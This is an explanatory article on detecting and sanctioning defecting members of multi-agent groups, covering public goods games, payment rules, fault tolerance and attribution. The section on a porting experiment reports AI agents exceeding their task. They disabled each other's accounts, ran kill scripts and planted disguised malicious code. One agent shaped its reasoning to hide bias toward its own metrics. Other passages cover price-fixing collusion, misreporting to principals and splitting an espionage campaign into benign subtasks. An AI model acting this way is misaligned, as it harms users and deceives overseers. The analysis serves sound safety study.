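# Defectors in multi-agent systems: detecting members whose objectives diverge from the group's, and the limits of expelling them

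## Members, shared payoffs and what counts as defection

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose separate choices combine into one result. The members may be people, firms, robots or, increasingly, AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many such groups share a purpose, such as keeping a park clean or building working software, and any of them may contain a member that works for something else, usually called a defector. A group that suspects it has a defector must identify that member and then choose a response. Expulsion is the most final response, and whether it helps depends on why the member did harm, how good the evidence is, and what the group loses along with the member.

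Economists and psychologists have studied the problem for decades in laboratory games with people, and AI researchers took it up later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that faithfully serve their own users can still end up in conflict if those users want different things. The question became more practical in 2026, when swarms of AI agents coordinated in settings where their developers wanted them to work alone, as *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts.

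### Terms

The shared payoff is the quantity the group exists to increase. Private utility is what an individual member gains or loses. The two may rise and fall together, as in a partnership that splits its profits, but they don't have to.

A member's effective objective is the objective that best explains what it does, regardless of its assignment or what it says about itself. The idea follows the "behavioral objective" that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines for trained AI systems. This is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise or, more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers goals from actions, would recover. Under this definition even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so the concept is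 useful only when a member's actions work coherently towards some outcome.

A harder problem is that a member can have a spotless record and an effective objective that nobody has yet identified. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" explain its record equally well, and observers can tell which objective it has only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

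A defector is a member whose effective objective leads it to act against the shared payoff. A healthy member acts for the shared payoff, even if it sometimes errs or behaves unusually. A defector need not be malicious, and a single bad act is not enough to show that a member is one.

### The public goods game

The standard model of the problem is the public goods game. Four members hold 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used these numbers with people playing for money. If a member contributes g tokens and the group contributes T in total, the member ends the round with

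20 − g + 0.4 × T

A token is worth 1 to a member that keeps it. If the member puts it in the project instead, the token is worth 0.4 to that member and 1.6 to the group of four as a whole. Keeping the token gives the member 0.6 more whatever the other three do, so economists call it a dominant strategy.

Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, work out the main cases. If everyone contributes everything, each member earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one member keeps its tokens, it earns 20 + 24 = 44 and the other three earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. The formula also gives the cases in between:

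| Members who keep everything | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

If the shared payoff is the group total, each free-rider reduces it by 12 tokens. Two free-riders are enough to leave each contributor with 16 tokens, less than they would have without the project.

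Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, and people come fairly close to that. Fehr and Gächter found that in groups that could not punish each other, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the last of ten rounds, and the rest gave only a little. Recent studies, including *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) and *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), run the same kind of game with language models instead of people. The main simulations in these two papers also use a return of 0.4.

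### One harmful act, five sources

When the record of a round shows that one member contributed nothing, at least five explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

The member may be a free-rider, a defector that takes the group's benefits while saving its own effort. It does not aim to harm the others, and it responds to incentives. Keeping its 20 tokens leaves it 12 better off than contributing them, so a reliable penalty of more than 12 makes contributing the better choice.

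A saboteur gains when the group loses. If it values each token another member loses as much as a token of its own, withholding 20 tokens brings it the same 12, plus the 24 that the other three lose between them, so the penalty has to exceed 36 to deter it. If it values the damage more than that, or has no use for tokens, no fine the group can collect will deter it. The group then has to limit what the saboteur can access or remove it from the group.

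Two members may also be working together. If both keep their tokens, they earn 36 each, and if they vouch for each other, a review that relies on members' own reports may clear both. Reviewers then have to look at pairs and the channels between them, but closing those channels may not be enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing experiments in which three to eight AI agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. With a private back-channel, the agents had agreed on price floors by round three. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

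An outsider may take over a member by stealing its credentials or planting instructions in what it reads. While that lasts, the outsider's goal is the member's effective objective, so the member counts as a defector under the definition. The sensible response is to shut the intruder out and restore the member, since expelling it doesn't fix the vulnerability. An outsider doesn't always need to break in. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to split an espionage campaign into subtasks, which other Claude instances then carried out. Because each subtask looked benign on its own, inspecting each instance separately is weak protection against this kind of attack.

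The last possibility is honest error. The member sent its tokens but they never arrived, or it misread the rules. Groups of AI agents make many such errors. In one of Anthropic's trials, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, under the same name. A naming convention fixes that problem, while a penalty would only have punished members that were not defecting.

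Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing, conflict is failure among agents that want different things, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, as in a market. They treat incompetence and security weaknesses separately. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, concludes that common standards and error handling reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow from what the agents stand to gain. That seems right, but the paper also holds that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards whatever maximises their utility, regardless of safety training. This much stronger claim assumes that agents maximise utility consistently, which even people playing for money failed to do.

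The line between collusion and useful teamwork is unsettled. A separate paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), on collusion in simulated markets, lists it as an open problem. In the pricing experiments, a price floor was good cooperation from the sellers' point of view, but their customers would have seen it as a cartel.

### The same conduct under different shared payoffs

Calling an agent a defector requires saying what it defected from, and a second experiment by Anthropic shows what can happen when nobody has specified this. The researchers put a Python backend, the server side of an application, on one virtual machine. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own machine, were assigned to port it to different languages, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour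 runs for each model they tested.

Anderson calls the three goals slightly different, which they were as written, but each agent's success undid the work of the other two. All the models quickly took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to fight it. Agents disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One instance of Opus 4.8 named its kill script to look like a system health monitor.

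Runs ended when one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the four hours ran out with nothing settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or ran out of time. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had first locked the others out and then let them back in.

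Several of the Mythos 5 truces were contests in which the agents would compare the application's performance in each language and keep the fastest version. In one, the Rust agent had worked out beforehand that Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself in its reasoning not to look as if it was choosing metrics to favor Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and dropped the task their users had given them.

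The logs alone don't show which agents defected, because that depends on what the shared payoff is, and someone has to state it first. If it is one working backend in any language, all three agents defected while the kill scripts ran and stopped defecting with the truce. If it is that every user gets the migration they asked for, nothing the agents did could have achieved it, and the agents that conceded failed their users completely. If only the Rust user's wishes count, the Rust agent never defected, even when it used malware.

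The lockouts were also effectively expulsions. Agents with administrator rights removed other members they had mistaken for saboteurs, when those members were following instructions just as the administrators were.

The runs show how such a conflict can unfold and end, but how often anything like this happens outside the laboratory is unknown. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test but gives no details. A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), notes that the researchers created the contradiction on purpose, granted the administrator rights themselves and tested only Claude models.

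### Repeated play

In a single round, the free-rider always does better. Repetition can change this, because the others can make their future cooperation depend on how a member acts now. How much that matters to a member depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a token in the next round is worth 0.9 tokens now. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round.

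Suppose all four members contribute everything until someone fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. A member that keeps contributing earns 32 a round, worth 32 / (1 − δ) in total. A member that defects earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, worth 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when

32 ≥ 44(1 − δ) + 20δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a member's discounted payoff is 320 from cooperating and 224 from defecting, so the member does better by cooperating. At δ = 0.3 the payoffs are about 46 and 53, and the threat of punishment no longer deters defection.

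The calculation assumes that there is no known last round. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish member has no reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The power to exclude can prevent this. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which purely selfish players who can ostracise non-cooperators keep cooperating until the final round.

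The threat that cooperation will collapse keeps a patient free-rider contributing, but it doesn't restrain a saboteur, which wants that collapse. By withholding its tokens once, a saboteur can permanently bring the group down from 128 tokens a round to 80.

### Noisy records

So far the members have known who did what, but under imperfect monitoring they see only noisy signs of each other's actions. In the rounds without punishment, Fehr and Gächter showed players only the group's total. A total of 60 could come from one member contributing nothing and three contributing 20 each, or from four members contributing 15 each. Working out which member caused a shortfall is called the problem of attribution.

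When the response to apparent defection is drastic, noise can end cooperation even if nobody defects. Suppose all four members are healthy and contribute every time, but each contribution has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. The chance that all four arrive is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent. Under the unforgiving rule above, the group will stop cooperating after about 25 rounds on average.

The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that one review of a healthy member flags it as a defector. The miss rate, β, is the chance that one review of a defector clears it. A stricter standard of proof usually lowers α and raises β. The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of defectors among the members under review. The lower the base rate, the larger the share of flagged members that are healthy.

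### Responses, from watching to expulsion

A group that may be wrong has reason to start with responses it can take back. In rough order of severity, it can:

1. watch the member more closely, with more frequent or more detailed reviews;
2. warn it, or enter the incident in its reputation, the record of past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it;
3. fine it, or keep a deposit that it put up on entry;
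4. repair it, for instance by retraining an AI model or restoring a clean copy after a takeover;
5. narrow its permissions, so that it can do less damage;
6. suspend it, which means removing it for a limited time;
7. expel it for good.

The order in the middle of the list is debatable. Retraining may change an AI agent far more than a week's suspension would, and a fine may be as bad as removal for a poor member. Graduated sanctions start with the mildest penalties on such a list and become more severe for repeated or more serious offences.

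How much the remaining members gain directly from expelling the free-rider depends on whether the return on a contributed token changes with group size. *Behavior is Not Enough* defines this return as a multiplier divided by the size of the group, here 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. If the free-rider leaves and the remaining three split the same multiplied pot, each earns 1.6 × 60 / 3 = 32, up from 24. If the return stays at 0.4 per member, as with a park that one more visitor does not wear out, each still earns 0.4 × 60 = 24. Expulsion then benefits them only if it deters other members from free-riding.

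## Payment rules that align members, and the members they do not reach

A group can use payment rules instead of expulsion, changing members' private utility so that each does best for itself by serving the group. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. These rules can work well for members that want the payments, but some rules also make the group more vulnerable to a member that doesn't want them.

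### Dividing the output

Members of a group can often see only what they produced together, not how hard each of them worked. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if the members of such a group divide their whole output among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead everyone to work efficiently.

In a simple example, four members produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts. An effort of e costs a member e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e, while each extra unit adds 1 to output. More effort therefore benefits the group as long as e is below 1. If all four supply an effort of 1, output is 4 and the total cost is 2, which leaves welfare of 2, or 0.5 each.

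With equal shares, a member receives only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at an effort of 0.25. Output is 1, the effort costs 0.125 in total, and welfare drops to 0.875. Fixed but unequal shares do no better. For instance, if one member takes the whole output, only that member works, and welfare is 0.5. Under equal shares, all four members free-ride mildly, which is a reason to examine the payment rule before looking for a defector.

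The theorem also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay and rules under which members fine each other. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. In the example, if all four supply 1 and one of them then cuts its effort by a small amount d, that member saves about d and the output falls by d. To deter the cut, the rule has to reduce that member's pay by about d. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to reduce everyone's pay by d, or 4d in total. The group has only d less to divide, so the other 3d would have to leave the group.

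The theorem assumes that every unit of money is worth the same to a member. Rasmusen (1987) shows that it no longer holds when members are risk averse. The group can then fine one member at random after a shortfall and give the money to the rest, because a small chance of a heavy fine deters a risk-averse member more than a certain loss of the same average amount. In a group of four with one slacker, however, a random fine hits a member that did nothing wrong three times out of four.

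Holmström found that paying members by how they compare with each other helps only through the information the comparison provides, so making them compete doesn't solve the problem by itself either.

### Collective penalties

Efficiency returns if an outsider may keep or destroy the output. Suppose each member receives 1 if the output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. When the other three supply 1 each, the fourth nets 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. Full effort by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by departing alone. But no effort by anyone is also an equilibrium, because a lone worker would bear an effort cost of 8 to earn 1.

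The members must also commit credibly to destroying output, and the scheme does not survive renegotiation, according to notes on *Holmstrom (1999)*, a later Holmström paper. If output narrowly misses the target at 3.9, the members would rather share it than see it destroyed, and if they expect to share it, they have no reason to fear the penalty. Giving the forfeited output to an owner avoids the waste but creates a new conflict of interest. The owner keeps 3.9 after a near miss and nothing after a success, so it could profit from bribing one member to slack.

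Now suppose that one member is idle and the others know it in advance. Each of the other three has to supply 4/3, which costs 0.89 and leaves 0.11. The idle member receives its full payment of 1. If two are idle, each of the others would have to supply 2, at a cost of 2, for a payment of 1. They stop working, and nobody receives anything. The table compares this with equal shares:

| Idle members | Equal shares: each worker keeps | Equal shares: each idle member keeps | Collective penalty: each worker keeps | Collective penalty: each idle member keeps |
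|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | – | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The case with one idle member is also an equilibrium, because none of the three workers gains by stopping and the idle member doesn't gain by starting. A free-rider that can convince the others it will never work therefore does better than in the efficient outcome. In larger groups with the same costs, the workers will cover for idle members as long as less than about 29 percent of the group is idle.

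If the workers don't know about the idle member, they supply 1 each, the output is 3, and each of them loses 0.5. Their combined payoff is 3 lower than if everyone had worked. Under equal shares, an idle member lowers the other three's combined payoff by only 0.19. The collective penalty therefore lets a saboteur do 3 of damage while forgoing only 0.5 itself. Supplying 0.99 instead of 1 would also be enough to leave everyone without pay. An honest error has the same effect, so at the 1 percent loss rate from the previous section, four healthy members go without pay in about 4 percent of rounds.

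People seem to respond to collective penalties. In a 2026 experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, summarised by Aarhus University, more than 700 participants in the UK played an online tax-reporting game where misreporting could earn them more. Some played alone and others earned rewards as part of a group, and the punishment fell either on the cheat or on the cheat's whole group. The risk of punishment reduced cheating, and punishing the whole group reduced it more than punishing the individual.

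The researchers suggest that concern for others may explain the difference. If so, the result is encouraging about free-riders who care about the other members, but we can learn little from it about saboteurs, who want to harm them. Participants in groups also cheated no more than those who played alone, most likely because they couldn't communicate, so groups that can talk may behave differently.

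### Paying members for the others' gains

Another family of rules, named after the economist Theodore Groves, pays each member whatever the other members gain from its choice. It then subtracts a fee that the member's own choice cannot affect. A member's private utility becomes

its own gain + the others' gains − a fixed fee

This is the group's total gain minus a constant, so whatever is best for the group is also best for the member.

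In the public goods game from the previous section, a contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.2 to the other three members together. If a fund pays the contributor another 1.2, it earns 1.6 by contributing the token and 1 by keeping it. A fee of 24 per member covers these payments when everyone contributes all 20 tokens. Each member then earns 32, as before, but a lone free-rider earns 20 instead of 44.

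This version needs a record of each member's contribution. If only the group's total is known, the fund can instead pay each member 1.2 tokens for every token in the project and charge each a fee of 96. Each member's incentive is the same, but one free-rider now costs each of the four members 24 tokens. The free-rider ends the round with 20 tokens, the three contributors end it with none, and the fund keeps 96. As in Holmström's proof, the money has to leave the group because nobody knows who shirked.

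The first assumption behind Groves payments is that the member cares about being paid. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, notes that transfers between players are often not viable, for example when someone is emotionally attached to an item that would be worth less to anyone else. An AI agent may also have no use for the tokens it is paid.

The rule also relies on the assumption that members care only about their own earnings and that a token is worth the same to all of them. A saboteur that values each token the others lose as much as one of its own breaks this assumption. Under the version with individual records, withholding its 20 tokens costs it 12 and the others 24, so it still comes out ahead. If the fund records only the total, the same act costs the others 96.

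Finally, members must not collude. Many Groves rules rely on what members report. For instance, a group might ask each member how much it would gain from a new tool before deciding whether to buy one. If two members each report a gain of 10 instead of 2, each raises the payment the other receives by 8. If the group would have bought the tool anyway, they lose nothing by exaggerating.

### Contracts between learning agents

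The members in Holmström's model know the payment rule and calculate their best response to it, whereas AI agents have to learn the rule from experience or read it in their instructions. Whoever pays the agents may be learning too.

The simplest arrangement is for agents to share their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for the smallest exchange of rewards that resolves a conflict between individual and group interests. In the public goods game, the answer takes one line of algebra. If every member keeps a share s of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the other three, contributing one more token changes its final earnings by

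−0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 − s

Members must therefore give away at least 60 percent of what they earn. Holmström's theorem does not apply here because the members share everything, including the tokens they kept, whereas in his model each member bears the cost of its own effort. A developer that trains all the agents can impose this exchange because it sets their rewards, but it cannot impose it on agents that others train.

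Other researchers study contracts between a principal, the party that wants the work done, and an agent that does it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) uses linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. In one test on mathematics problems, the agent could use a smaller or a larger version of the language model Llama 3.2. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. A second pair of models gave similar results.

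That is good evidence that a principal can find the right contract by trial and error. However, the researchers had already finished training the agent, so it could not discover that acting unmotivated might earn it a larger share. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which both sides learn, and cites work on agents that manipulate the principal's learning by misreporting.

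A contract can also fail when the agent wants the money. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies principals and agents that disagree about the effects of actions. For example, a bonus for finding bugs won't make an agent test its code if the agent believes testing never finds any. The principal has to infer such beliefs before it can write a contract that works.

Much less is available for whole teams. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) traces multi-agent contract design back to Holmström's paper and proposes an algorithm for it. Its researchers knew of no earlier one that could be implemented. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies Holmström's model to language-model agents. Its experiments vary an agent's share of the joint return, keep the available information the same, and check whether the agent's effort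 changes where the theory predicts.

Agents can also write the contract themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) uses a trading game in which nothing forces players to keep their promises to each other. The players therefore get to negotiate a contract before play begins, and if they haven't agreed within eight turns, they play without one. In two variants, a program enforces the agreement as structured terms. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a judge decides during play what the players agreed to. A program enforces the terms whatever the players argue later, but it can't handle situations they didn't foresee. A judge can handle those situations but may misread the agreement.

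### Members that payments do not move

Any large group is likely to contain members whose utilities the designer got wrong. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, users who shared files ran a legal risk and got nothing in return, and almost 70 percent of users shared nothing. Yet nearly half of all responses came from the top 1 percent of hosts, as Abraham, Dolev and colleagues recount in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). The standard model does not explain these generous users, and it would not explain a saboteur either.

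An ordinary equilibrium guarantees nothing if some members behave irrationally or collude, although *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that games with many players have some built-in resilience. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asked what a designer can guarantee in groups of any size. He calls a member faulty if it doesn't act on its incentives as the designer understands them. The designer knows only that there are at most k faulty members, not who they are or what they will do. They may be making mistakes, but Eliaz points out that they may also be malicious or want something the rules don't offer. He gives the example of Arab voters in Israel who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak.

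In a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each healthy member's action remains its best choice whichever members, up to k, are faulty and whatever they do, as long as the other healthy members follow the equilibrium. Equal shares meet this condition for any k, because in the example an effort of 0.25 is best whatever the others do. The collective penalty does not meet it for k = 1, because if one member stops working, the others may regret having supplied an effort of 1.

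Eliaz proved that a designer can achieve a broad class of goals this way in a group of n members if n is at least 3 and k is less than n/2 − 1. The goals have to meet two technical conditions, and the members have to know each other's preferences. By this formula, a group of ten can tolerate three faulty members and a group of five can tolerate one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a group of four can tolerate any.

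Abraham and colleagues distinguish members that collude for their own gain from members that might do anything. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k members can depart from it in a way that benefits any of them. It is t-immune if up to t members can do whatever they like without making the others worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium withstands both groups at once, so the k colluders gain nothing even if the t others help them. Eliaz instead uses k for the number of faulty members.

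Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in a review also titled *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, use a bargaining game to show that resilience does not guarantee immunity. If everyone stays at the table, each player gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a single irrational player who leaves reduces every other player's payoff from 2 to 0.

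The 2006 paper applies these ideas to groups that want to compute something from private data without a trusted party, such as rival companies that want an average across their databases. Each member ends up with a fragment of the result, and they have to pool the fragments to read it. A selfish member would like to collect the others' fragments and withhold its own.

The protocol discourages this by adding dummy rounds in which the fragments reveal nothing. Members can't tell a real round from a dummy until they have all sent their fragments, and if anyone withholds one, the others stop for good. Suppose the result is worth 1 to a member if everyone learns it and 3 if that member alone learns it. If a round is real with probability p, withholding brings 3p on average and sending brings 1, so sending is at least as good when p is no more than 1/3.

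One version of the protocol needs neither cryptography nor knowledge of the members' exact utilities. It works when fewer than a third of the members collude or behave arbitrarily, so a group of ten can withstand three such members in any combination. With cryptography, the same group can withstand four, although the colluders may gain a very small amount.

These guarantees fail when sending a message lowers the sender's payoff. The 2011 review gives a short proof. Some member has to send the first message for the group to achieve anything. If the recipient ignores all messages, the sender would have done better by not sending it. A robust equilibrium requires the sender's choice to be best whatever the recipient does, so no useful protocol is robust even to one selfish member and one arbitrary member, however large the group.

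Designers can settle for a weaker guarantee by assuming that selfish members prepare for the worst, or by accepting an equilibrium from which a member could gain a little by deviating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) takes the first approach. It divides members into Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR). Byzantine members may do anything, altruistic members follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational members depart from it whenever that benefits them. A protocol is BAR-tolerant if its guarantees hold for every member that is not Byzantine, whatever the rational members do to benefit themselves.

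One backup service, in which members store each other's data, doesn't rely on any member being altruistic. It makes deviating unprofitable, partly by giving extra work to members that respond late and letting members refuse service to those that fail to send expected messages. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery even if three of them failed.

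That robustness requires a trusted authority to decide who may join, and at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members may be Byzantine. The model also counts colluders as Byzantine, so in a group of eleven, three selfish members who collude reach the limit.

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) proposes a measure of the damage that malicious members do. This "price of malice" compares how a group fares when some members are malicious and the rest are selfish with how it fares when all are selfish. The paper studies a network in which each computer either pays 1 for anti-virus software or risks infection. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all the unprotected ones connected to it. Malicious computers falsely report having the software.

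In a row of nine computers where an infection costs 2, a virus can infect at most four machines if only the middle one installs the software. Each of the other eight then has an expected loss of 2 × 4/9, or about 0.89, which is less than the price of the software, so none of them buys it. If the middle computer falsely reported installing the software, the virus infects the whole row, and each of the eight loses 2.

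Malicious members can sometimes make the others better off. Selfish owners install too little security software on their computers because they ignore the protection it gives their neighbours. Very cautious owners who know that some of the computers are malicious may install more, and Moscibroda and colleagues found that the benefit can outweigh the harm. They call this the "Fear Factor". It depends on the selfish members knowing about the threat, and it doesn't change the malicious members, which ignore financial incentives. The researchers conclude that often the only solution is to defend the system against such members or keep their number small.

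## Tracing a bad result to the member who caused it

To fine or expel a defector, the group has to identify them. A fall in the shared payoff can be strong evidence that someone defected without being any evidence of who it was.

### One signal for two members

Suppose A and B work on a project together in repeated rounds. Each can work or shirk, and neither sees what the other does. They see only whether the round succeeds, which has probability 0.9 if both work and 0.6 if either shirks. On average, each earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 3 and the other loses 1. These payoffs come from *Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of course notes on repeated games.

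Over 100 rounds, A and B can expect about 10 failures if both work and about 40 if one of them always shirks, whether that is A or B. Forty failures would therefore leave little doubt that someone was shirking, but a reviewer who suspected both equally at the start would still suspect both equally at the end.

This limits what penalties can do. Suppose A has to pay B a fine of 4 after every failure. Shirking saves A 1 but makes a failure 0.3 more likely, which costs A 1.2 in expected fines, so A works. But B now collects 4 whenever the project fails. If B shirks, it saves 1 and also gains 1.2 in expected fines, so it has more reason to shirk than before. To keep both members working, the penalty has to fall on each of them.

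Each member must lose at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33, after a failure. Since 10 percent of rounds fail even when both work, this penalty reduces each member's average payoff per round by 0.33, from 2 to 1.67.

In a repeated game, they can impose this loss by giving up future cooperation. After each failure, they draw lots to decide whether to stop working permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probability of stopping must be about 22 percent. At 0.99, 2 percent is enough, because patient members have more to lose. The average payoff is 1.67 in both cases. Wolitzky proves that no equilibrium in which the two always act alike can do better, however patient they are. He also explains informally why treating them differently doesn't bring both close to 2.

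### A second signal

Now suppose each member's part of the project has its own test. A's part passes with probability 0.9 if A works and 0.6 if A shirks, whatever B does, and the same goes for B's part. A member whose part fails pays 4 to the other.

Shirking still saves a member 1 but costs it 1.2 in expected payments. This time the other member has no reason to shirk either, because it can't make its partner's part fail. If both work, each pays 0.4 a round on average and receives 0.4, so both keep the full 2. Patient members will pay when they owe, since refusing would end the cooperation.

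A single test result is still weak evidence. The miss rate is 60 percent and the false-positive rate is 10 percent, so if members were expelled after their first failed test, a member that always works would last ten rounds on average. Payments can still be based on the test despite these errors, because healthy members get back, on average, what they pay.

### Pairwise identifiability

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give a general condition that separates the two cases. For any two members, no deviation by one may produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. The table shows the probabilities in the example, in percent:

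| | Project succeeds | Project fails | Both parts pass | Only B's part fails | Only A's part fails | Both parts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 90 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Only A shirks | 60 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Only B shirks | 60 | 40 | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |

If the members see only the project's result, the last two rows are identical. If each part is tested separately, the rows differ, because A's part alone fails in 36 percent of rounds when A shirks and in 6 percent when B shirks.

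The exact condition, called pairwise identifiability, uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that do not follow from the others by scaling and adding. For each member i, let Pᵢ be a matrix with one row for each of i's actions and one column for each outcome. Each row holds the probabilities of the outcomes when i takes that action and everyone else acts as agreed. Placing Pᵢ on top of Pⱼ gives a taller matrix, Pᵢⱼ. Members i and j are pairwise identifiable if

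rank(Pᵢⱼ) = rank(Pᵢ) + rank(Pⱼ) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 because the row in which everyone acts as agreed belongs to both matrices. In the example, each member's matrix has rank 2, so the combined matrix must have rank 3. It has only rank 2 with the project's result alone, but rank 3 with separate tests.

If every pair of members meets this condition, and the evidence also reveals deviations, the group can replace collective losses with transfers from one member to another. Under some further technical conditions, members who are patient enough can then sustain almost any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each member more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. The transfers don't have to be money. For example, a member that fails its test can work for a few rounds while the other rests.

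The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but members may still end up in a bad one, such as one where they shirk forever. The condition also covers only deviations by one member at a time, so the evidence may not expose two members who shirk together.

### A partnership that patience does not rescue

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows how much a group can lose when the condition fails. Two partners each choose any level of effort and see only whether they succeed. Their chance of success is the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and in one version an effort of a costs a partner 2.8a².

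In a single round, each partner supplies an effort of about 0.18 and earns 0.27. Together they would do best if each supplied about 0.36, and each would then earn 0.36. Only the sum of their efforts affects the result, so the evidence is the same whichever partner cuts effort by 0.1.

In the repeated game, equilibrium payoffs can't average more than 0.30 per partner for any discount factor below 1. The partners can reach 0.30 if each supplies an effort of 0.5 until the first failure, then returns to 0.18 permanently. Success is certain when both supply 0.5, so a failure proves that someone slacked, and partners who both supply 0.5 never trigger the penalty. This certainty requires them to work harder than is efficient.

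Radner and colleagues attribute the problem to both partners' efforts being hidden. Incentives for a member whose effort is hidden must include a reward after success as well as a penalty after failure. If the other partner's effort is visible, that partner can give up some of its own payoff to provide the reward. If both efforts are hidden, both partners need a reward after the same success, which is possible only if their average payoff is below the maximum.

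### Larger groups need more evidence

Pairwise identifiability requires the evidence to differ depending on which member caused the bad result, but it sets no minimum difference, because very patient members can make up for weak evidence. In large groups, the patience required can become unrealistic.

Suppose a group records only whether all contributions arrived, and each contribution has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. One member's choice affects the record only if all the others' contributions arrive. The chance of that is 97 percent in a group of four, 37 percent in a group of 100 and 0.004 percent in a group of 1,000. A single defector in the largest group would therefore almost never change the record.

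Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that, with this kind of independent noise, the information needed to support cooperation at a given level of patience grows in proportion to the number of members. Randomly auditing individual members is nearly the most efficient way to collect it. Collective penalties can support cooperation only if the members' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group.

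A maple syrup cartel in Quebec monitors its more than 7,000 producers individually. It tracks each producer's sales and can search the premises of one that breaks the rules, so it doesn't have to threaten all of them with a price war.

### The group with and without a member

Another way to attribute a bad result is to estimate what would have happened without a particular member. The simplest such measure is the difference reward, which is the group's payoff with the member minus the group's payoff without that member. If it is negative, the group would have done better without the member. The difference reward works like the Groves payments described earlier, with the group's payoff without the member as the fee.

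The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, also takes smaller groups into account. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the group's payoff when that member joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

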